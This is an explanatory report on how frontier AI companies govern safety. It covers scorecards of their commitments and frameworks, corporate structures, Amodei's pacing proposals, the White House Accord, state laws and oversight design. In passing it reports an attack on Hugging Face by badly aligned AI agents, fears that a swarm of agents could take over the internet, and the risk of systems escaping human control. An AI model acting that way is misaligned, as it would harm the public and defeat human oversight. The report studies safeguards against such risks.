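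All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only five published safety evaluations. Only two, Google and Inflection, showed that they had given the teams responsible for preventing misuse the authority or resources they needed. This fits the interview studies, in which ethics workers had responsibility but little power.

Some scores are too generous. The companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them received credit without making any such products. Wang and colleagues also gave Meta a point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, while noting that encryption on its services prevents the detection of some abuse.

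The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the second round. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that suited the commitments. Measuring the effect of signing would have required scoring the same companies before July 2023.

### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

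At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks from AI. Each framework was supposed to define an intolerable level of risk, and the companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. The deadline was the next summit, in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that month that most signatories had fallen short.

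Four more companies later signed, bringing the total to 20. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that by the end of 2025, 12 of them had published frameworks and six had published nothing. The other two were IBM and Samsung. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered on-device AI.

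Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise earned more than a phrase such as "may consider". The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the third-highest-scoring framework, which belongs to the Emirati company G42.

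The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since those industries had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best promise any rival had made on each criterion would score 54%. On governance, which includes who decides and who checks the decision, it would score 75%, while the median score was 20%. Companies evidently know how to write such rules, so most have probably preferred not to bind themselves.

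All 12 companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Eight scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Several frameworks also measured a model's danger relative to competitors' models. If every company does this, each can lower its standards because the others have, without breaking its own policy.

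Anthropic's score is based on its May 2025 policy, which included the promise to pause that it dropped in February 2026. Developers change their frameworks often enough that a score can soon be out of date. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker without explanation, and *Silent Revision* (2026) sets out to measure changes that developers did not disclose.

### Grades from outside experts

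The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes grades for AI companies twice a year to put pressure on them through their reputations. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and survey answers from companies that chose to respond. The highest possible score was 4.3, for an A+.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. Meta got a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Eight of these companies were also in the previous edition, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced in December. Four of the eight now had a lower grade, and one, Meta, had a higher one.

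The companies scored worst on existential safety, meaning preparation for systems that might escape human control. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. The experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. These four companies have different owners but retreated from similar promises within a few years, as one would expect if competition was the cause.

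The index does not show that Anthropic's models are safer than Meta's. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. An outside panel gave the grades, but the institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, decided what the panel would grade.

Scores can also vary widely with the method. In the SaferAI study, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind the same 20% but Meta only 5%. SaferAI counted only what the frameworks promised, while the other two scorecards also covered matters such as published safety research. A difference of a few points on any one scorecard should therefore carry little weight.

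### What documents leave out

Public documents can show whether a company made a promise, how precise it was and whether the wording has changed. Sometimes they also show that the company broke it. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which promised to share the results of its safety tests but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. xAI's draft framework had also set specific danger thresholds, which the final version left out. By then, Grok 4's results in hacking tests had already exceeded the draft's thresholds.

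Such cases are easy to check because anyone can see that a report is missing or a sentence was deleted. But most promises concern what happens inside a company, such as whether a safety team had enough time or whether an executive ignored its advice. Here, a careful company that publishes little can score worse than a careless one whose lawyers write good policies. If Meyer and Rowan are right that organisations keep formal policies apart from daily work, scores based on policies will miss the most important failures.

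When METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal system in 2026, they found weaknesses that no published framework would have revealed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders could rigorously assess safety and security practices at the leading companies. No outside body seems to have published such an audit of whether the Seoul signatories follow their own frameworks.

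### Company structure and the scores

The two companies with the most unusual structures, OpenAI and Anthropic, came first and second on all three scorecards. The table compares their results with those of companies with other structures.

| Company | Form of control | White House commitments | Seoul framework | Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nonprofit | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust and founder votes | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
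| Google | Listed, founders hold most votes | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | Listed, ordinary votes | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | Listed, founder holds most votes | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Amazon | Listed, ordinary votes | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Inflection | PBC | 37% | None published | Not graded |
| xAI | Former PBC | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |

The PBC form alone does not guarantee a good score. Inflection was a PBC when it signed both sets of promises, but it scored well below Microsoft and Amazon on the first and published no framework under the second. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, so Inflection may have had few people left to do the work. Elon Musk's xAI began as a benefit corporation in 2023 and gave up that status in 2024.

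The high scores of OpenAI and Anthropic and their unusual legal structures could also have a common cause. Founders who worried about AI chose those structures and also hired safety researchers, who write the reports that earn points. In that case, the scores reflect the founders' values more than the power of a nonprofit or a trust. This would be some evidence of good intent, although publishing a report is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a model.

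Part of the link is circular, because the scorecards give points for governance itself. SaferAI weighted four areas equally, and Anthropic's best score was 49%, for governance. Without that area, Anthropic would average 29% and OpenAI 33%, which reverses their order. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all scored 21% on risk analysis and evaluation, although they have very different owners.

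## Governance designs and the ways they fail

High governance scores reflect a company's written rules. OpenAI's directors had full written authority when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but they gave way within five days. The record of AI laboratories and older companies suggests six ways a safeguard can fail.

A company may depend on investors or computing suppliers who want it to move faster. Its staff may own shares that lose value when it is careful. Someone may have the power to amend or dissolve the company's safeguards. Rivals may keep going while the careful company waits. Overseers may come to rely on the company they oversee. A government may punish restraint or require what a safeguard forbids.

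| Route to failure | Design meant to block it | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on capital and computing | Cash reserves, several suppliers, a patient owner | In 2024 OpenAI's investors could ask for their money back if it did not restructure | AI companies sign computing contracts years ahead |
| Staff equity | Safety-linked pay, mission bonds, a workers' chamber | OpenAI's staff helped to reverse their board's decision | Safety is hard to measure, and workers with shares are investors too |
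| Powers to amend or dissolve | An outsider's consent to any change | OpenAI kept nonprofit control after talks with two attorneys general | The outsider may be inattentive or have other aims |
| Rivals who do not follow | Laws or agreements that bind every developer | Four leading companies weakened or dropped similar promises to pause | Competition law, secrecy and foreign rivals |
| Capture of the overseer | Evaluators whom the company neither picks nor pays | Pollution auditors in India became more honest under such rules | Evaluators still need the company's cooperation |
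| State coercion | Courts, legislatures and more than one government | A court ruled for Anthropic against the Pentagon after six months | Courts are slow and cannot make a government buy |

A governance design that limits one party's influence can increase another's. For example, giving a cloud supplier non-voting shares prevents it from choosing directors but leaves more power with the founders.

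### Owners, trustees and entrenchment

Foundations can wait longer for returns than venture capital funds can, and Danish foundation-owned companies have lasted well. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* draws two lessons from research on such companies, and the two are in tension. The first is that foundation directors should keep some distance from the company's managers, or they may adopt the managers' aims. The second is that companies do better when those directors think of themselves as "virtual owners". OpenAI has not kept that distance, since nearly the same people sat on both its boards when its new structure took effect. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which gives them little time to feel like owners.

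Trustees would have more power over a particular decision if they could veto it. The Purpose Foundation has held a narrow veto since 2018 over Ecosia, a German search engine that spends its profits on planting trees. Ecosia's founder gave the foundation a special share that lets it block a sale of the company or a change that would let owners take out the profits. The foundation can't run Ecosia or make money from it, so the veto adds little entrenchment. The veto doesn't prevent gradual drift in how the search engine works.

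An AI company could require its trustees to approve the release of any model above a stated level of danger. The trustees would need their own technical staff, a budget that managers can't cut and terms that managers can't shorten. Without these, they would probably approve whatever the managers proposed, as Michels would have expected.

Someone must also be able to act against trustees who never object. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue careless trustees, but Anthropic's trust serves a purpose instead of named people. The company's legal advisers say that the company and groups of long-standing shareholders can sue. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but would be unlikely to sue trustees who allowed a profitable but dangerous strategy. A law could let the state's attorney general sue, as with charities,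 though this would also give an elected official more influence over the company.

All these designs take power from investors and give it to someone else. At Google and Anthropic, much of it went to the founders. Google's founders had enough votes to save its weapons pledge but did not use them. Etsy's managers had no such votes, and they lost control of the company about two years after it listed. A board may give up its mission under pressure from investors who can remove it, but it may also do so without that pressure.

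In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued that founders' extra votes should expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders vote to extend them. They reasoned that founders may keep control after their skill has faded. Expiry suits an ordinary company, but in a company with a public mission it could return control to the investors whom the founders meant to keep out.

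It would be better to separate founders' powers. Founders need votes on mergers and board seats to keep out a hostile buyer, but they don't need the power to dissolve a trust that oversees them. Anthropic's founders have both. If dissolving the trust also required a court's consent, they could still fight off a buyer but could no longer remove their overseer on their own.

### Changing what staff stand to lose

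Extra votes for founders do not stop superstakeholders from leaving. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers linking pay to safety as one remedy. Many companies grant performance share units, which turn into more or fewer shares after about three years, depending on whether the company has met its targets. An AI company could make avoiding accidents one of those targets.

Suppose a three-month delay costs a $1 trillion company $5 billion in profit, and its share price falls by the same 0.5%. An employee with $17 million of shares, roughly the average at Anthropic excluding founders, loses $85,000. A safety award of $100,000 would more than make up for that. OpenAI's staff faced a far larger loss in November 2023, when some investors considered valuing their own stakes in the company at zero, and no ordinary bonus could have offset it. Safety-linked pay can therefore help with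 routine delays but is little use in a crisis that threatens the company.

Someone also has to judge whether the company was safe, and the chapter favors an outside body, such as Anthropic's trust, over a board that may itself have drifted. The timing of the awards is harder to fix. A model's biases may show up quickly, but a researcher's work could contribute to a disaster long after a three-year award has paid out, and few recruits would accept a much longer wait. Awards that shrink with every reported accident also give staff a reason not to report them.

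The chapter's other remedy is to borrow from people who care about the mission and use the cash to pay staff and suppliers, who would then need fewer shares. One option is a corporate social responsibility bond, which the company doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals. Another is flexible low-yield paper, a low-interest debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission, diluting existing shareholders. If Anthropic had owed such a debt, with terms tied to its promise to pause, dropping the promise in February 2026 would have immediately cost its shareholders money.

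The obstacle is finding lenders. OpenAI's donations of about $130 million are a rough guide to what people will give an AI laboratory to support its mission. A bond that raised the same amount, which the company could keep in return for accepting the delay, would cover 2.6% of the $5 billion. The chapter also noted that private start-ups cannot raise money from the ordinary public. Anthropic can now do so because it is listed, so it could find out how many people would buy such a bond.

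In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras (2025) would give staff more power instead of changing their pay. She argues that regulators know too little about a technology that keeps changing, so they either stifle good work or let the industry guide them. The people who build AI know more and have many kinds of ethical concerns, but they have no formal say. Ferreras proposes that workers elect a second chamber to sit beside the shareholders' board. The two chambers would choose the top managers together, and each could veto major strategic decisions. German law gives workers less power than this. At large companies, they elect half of the supervisory board, but the shareholders' side chooses the chair, who can break a tie.

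OpenAI's crisis is a problem for this proposal. A workers' chamber would almost certainly have vetoed Altman's dismissal, since more than 90% of the staff signed the letter supporting him. Ferreras expects workers to counterbalance investors, but staff with millions of dollars in shares are investors too. Her veto would be safer if workers could use it only to block the release of dangerous models. Each worker, including contractors and others with few shares, should also have an equal vote, which Anthropic's Class E stock does not provide.

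### Amodei's three steps

Designs inside one company can't restrain its rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposed a plan for the whole industry. Amodei argued for acting then because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

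His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with their governments' support.
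3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

By mid-October, six employees of the outside evaluator METR had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they hide. Anthropic gives other evaluators less favorable terms. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review.

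Anthropic also chooses its evaluators and pays one of them. It said it would fund the consulting firm Accenture's work directly, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic added that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. More than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, asked that evaluators have no other significant business with frontier AI companies. METR says it takes no money from those companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions METR's independence because the co-founder of one of its funders now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.

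A field experiment in India suggests that inspectors report more honestly when the companies they inspect don't choose or pay them. Factories in Gujarat used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly moved some factories to a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. An evaluator's opinion of an AI model is harder to recheck than a pollution reading, so independence probably matters even more in AI evaluation.

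Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since some bank supervisors work alongside the staff of the banks they supervise, but that experience is not reassuring. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found its supervisors too deferential to the banks. Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011, said the New York Fed fired her for refusing to change a finding critical of Goldman. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

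### What competitors may agree

The second step runs into competition law. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) notes that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that rival laboratories could discuss joint limits on their pace. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that opponents could describe a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

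Good motives are a poor defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers whose members refused to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the Court did not accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety would be making a similar argument.

Antitrust law still allows each company to slow down alone and announce it. Companies may also jointly ask Congress for a law, share safety research and set technical standards, provided the standards do not disguise a limit on output. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research a more lenient legal test and limits damages if the partners register their project, but Holland & Knight finds that such statutes protect companies only partially. The Justice Department can say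 in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan. Even then, private plaintiffs could sue for three times their losses.

A law that sets the same limit for every developer avoids the problem, because companies don't have to agree anything with their rivals. Critics see a cartel in that too. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, and The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies his argument to Amodei. The White House has given critics some grounds for suspicion. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 it discussed its rules for frontier models with the largest companies but kept the rulebook private, which annoyed smaller laboratories. Amodei's rules would cover only frontier companies and so would not burden most start-ups, but a challenger would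 face the full cost of complying just as it came close enough to threaten the leaders.

For the third step, Amodei described four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on the arms treaties of the 1970s. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can tell from outside a data centre whether the AI there is training its successor or answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell, but China and the United States would each have to admit evaluators the other trusts. By December the two governments had gone no further than an incident hotline and a promise of talks.

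### The White House Accord

President Trump rejected a slowdown. On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary commitment. Each company promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, a team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure managers fix the problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method.

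On 3 December, officials met the signatories and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls, and they aim to have the board committee meet by then. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that started work in October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), has told AI laboratories to report incidents. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due in February.

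These dates make the Accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments to the White House, on which companies averaged 53%. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they may not learn what the auditor found. The Accord contains no penalty for a company that ignores it. It also calls for companies to meet and agree on standards, but because it is not a law, it can't protect them from competition suits when they do.

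### What the law requires

State laws go further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires those reports within 72 hours. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure. Illinois's SB 315 also requires outside audits. The value of these audits will depend on who chooses the auditors, how much they may see and whether a bad report has consequences.

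Disclosure laws can lead companies to separate formal compliance from actual practice. Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that a company will, if necessary, make one submission for the law and another "for real". He values the reports that companies now publish, but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that an unwilling company couldn't easily game.

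Fines are small compared with the cost of waiting. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, one five-thousandth of the $5 billion cost of the delay. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual sales. A company with annual sales of $68 billion, four times Anthropic's sales from July to September 2026, could be fined up to about $2 billion. The Commission's power to have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market is probably a stronger threat.

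California's law also protects staff who assess or manage critical safety risks. Their company may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law does not protect disclosures to outside safety researchers, and OpenAI suspected the three researchers it dismissed in the autumn of leaking model designs to one.

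Liability instead makes a company pay for harm after it happens. Suppose the three-month delay would cut the chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage by two percentage points. On average, this would save the public $10 billion, twice what the delay costs. A company that expected to pay for all the damage would choose to wait. A company worth $50 billion could not lose more than that, so waiting would save it $1 billion on average, and it would release the model. Steven Shavell described this weakness in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Even a company worth $1 trillion would have no financial reason to wait if the victims had less than an even chance of winning in court.

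In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asks for a federal law with five elements. Companies would have to assess risks before releasing a frontier model and whenever they start training a new one or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Regulators could stop models that passed set levels of capability without matching safeguards, although Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposes no figures for those levels. He wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and companies to stay liable for careless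 harm even if they comply with the law.

Anthropic adopted weaker versions of some of these rules itself. It is trying a 14-day wait, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If the whole wait were added to a 120-day development cycle, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by 12%, and 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50% to 75%. The true effect would be smaller, because older models could keep working during the wait. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He also said that no incident had prompted the postponement, which makes it better evidence of good intent than the pauses that followed break-ins.

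### One delay in three companies

In the earlier example, a three-month delay costs a $1 trillion company $5 billion. Suppose the safety team asked for this delay and got it. The table shows who could still end it early in a company like Anthropic, in one owned by a foundation, and in an ordinary listed company that needs a regulator's permission to release a model.

| Who wants to end it | Founder-controlled PBC | Foundation-owned company | Company under an outside veto |
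|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and board | Can do so | Can do so unless the foundation objects | Cannot |
| Founders or foundation | Can press the managers, but need all seven founders to dissolve the trust | Can replace the directors | Cannot |
| Outside investors | Cannot | Can if the company needs new money | Can only lobby or sue |
| Staff | Can threaten to leave | Can threaten to leave | Cannot |
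| Government | Can use laws, orders or contracts | Can use laws, orders or contracts | Can overrule or replace the regulator |

In the founder-controlled company, outside investors and employees together own about 86% of the shares, so they bear $4.3 billion of the delay's cost. They can't outvote the founders and would probably lose in court. After their pledges to charity, the founders bear only about $20 million each. The company also has enough cash to wait. The delay is therefore safe from outsiders, but it lasts only as long as the chief executive and a majority of the directors support it.

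Investors may not object to a company postponing training. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced that it would do so, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, especially as Amodei's essay also described how fast Claude was helping Anthropic write its own software. The company had also released two new frontier models that month, so it was not giving up any sales yet.

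In the second company, the foundation holds 26% of the shares and appoints the directors. It bears $1.3 billion of the cost, and the other owners bear $3.7 billion but cannot vote the directors out. The foundation could end the delay in a day if it thought the managers were too slow. Novo Nordisk's foundation replaced most of that company's independent directors for that reason. Investors have no votes, but if the company needs $20 billion that quarter, they can refuse to provide it until the model is on sale.

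Nobody inside the third company can end the delay. The delay may also cost the company less, because the regulator holds back rivals too. If $4 billion of the $5 billion would have gone to competitors, the company now loses only $1 billion and has less reason to fight the delay. But five such companies would lose $5 billion between them, which gives them a shared reason to lobby. If the president can dismiss the regulator, they need to persuade only the president.

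The result changes if only the safety team wants the delay. In the first two companies, the team then has to convince the people who run the company, or trustees or foundation directors who may take months to act. Only the outside veto can force a delay that managers, owners and staff all oppose, so it can make up for a lack of good intentions, whereas the first two designs only protect those that exist.

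### Who oversees the overseer

A regulator with a veto can also become careless or captured. Adding a second overseer to watch the first doesn't solve this, because the second can fail in the same ways, and so can every overseer added after it.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that some farmers and fishers avoid this regress. For *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied communities that had shared pastures, water or fishing grounds for generations without ruining them. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers draw lots for fishing spots and move along by one spot each day. Each has a reason to turn up at his own spot and to notice anyone who has taken it. Because the people who lose from cheating watch for it themselves, nobody needs to watch a separate guard.

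Ostrom drew eight principles from the communities that lasted:

- Clear boundaries show who may use the resource.
- The rules suit local conditions.
- Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
- Disputes have a cheap and quick remedy.
- The government lets users make their own rules.
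- In larger systems, small groups work within bigger ones.

AI companies meet some of these conditions. They are few, each would gain from catching a cheating rival, and Amodei's plan would put evaluators in all of them. Graduated penalties would also help, since regulators hesitate to use a power that is too drastic for a first offence. A missed deadline might lead to a fine, a hidden incident to a longer waiting period, and repeated deceit to a ban on training.

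But Ostrom deliberately left out groups that could do major harm to outsiders or form a cartel. Alanya's fishers mostly hurt each other when they overfish, while AI companies can harm people who have no part in the agreement, and the companies might all gain from a weak rule that nobody enforces. Her fourth principle therefore needs to change so that the monitors of AI companies answer to the public who bear the risk, as well as to the companies.

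The separation of powers is a second answer. James Madison wrote in *The Federalist* in 1788 that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A constitution gives several bodies separate powers and a reason to defend them, so it doesn't need a perfect guardian at the top. In a similar design for AI, one body would assign evaluators, a levy on all developers would fund them, and the evaluators would publish their findings without needing permission. A separate agency would decide whether to stop a model, and courts would hear appeals. A company would have to win over several bodies to escape control. At present, Anthropic chooses its evaluators, pays one of them, limits what they see, and decides what to do about their findings.

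Dividing responsibility among several bodies has drawbacks. Evaluators can blame the agency for inaction while the agency blames them for unclear findings. More people also learn secrets that a rival or a foreign spy would want. And if all the bodies recruit from the same small group of AI specialists, they may share the same blind spots, as DiMaggio and Powell would predict.

### Why neither companies nor states can be trusted alone

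Many people who know the AI companies well think the companies' own governance structures cannot be enough. The employees who signed the "right to warn" letter in 2024 wrote that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would suffice. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reaches the same conclusion, arguing that staff and investors who doubt the dangers can always go to a less careful company. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation "as a complete solution".

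But states have their own incentives. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump answered Amodei's call for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leadership called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping limits on the use of its models. The civilian commission that took over American atomic energy after World War II still mostly made weapons. A government that believes it is in a race has the same reason to cut precautions as a company does, and it answers to no competition authority or bankruptcy court.

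The case for law still holds, because only a law can bind the companies that would never volunteer, but this affects how to write one. The agency that can stop a model should be separate from the departments that want to buy it, and its leaders should have fixed terms so that a president can't easily dismiss them. Fixed terms may not protect them in the United States, where presidents have increasingly claimed the right to remove the heads of independent agencies. State laws and European rules provide a partial backup, since a developer that sells worldwide has to satisfy more than one government.

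Private safeguards remain useful when the pressure comes from the state itself. In February 2026, no regulator was in a position to block the Pentagon's demands for Anthropic's models, and the company's managers refused them. Founder control made it harder for investors to punish such a refusal after the listing. A law that gave the government every important decision would remove this protection against state pressure.

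Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so Congress may consider Amodei's proposals. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, any federal law that slows AI development will need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.
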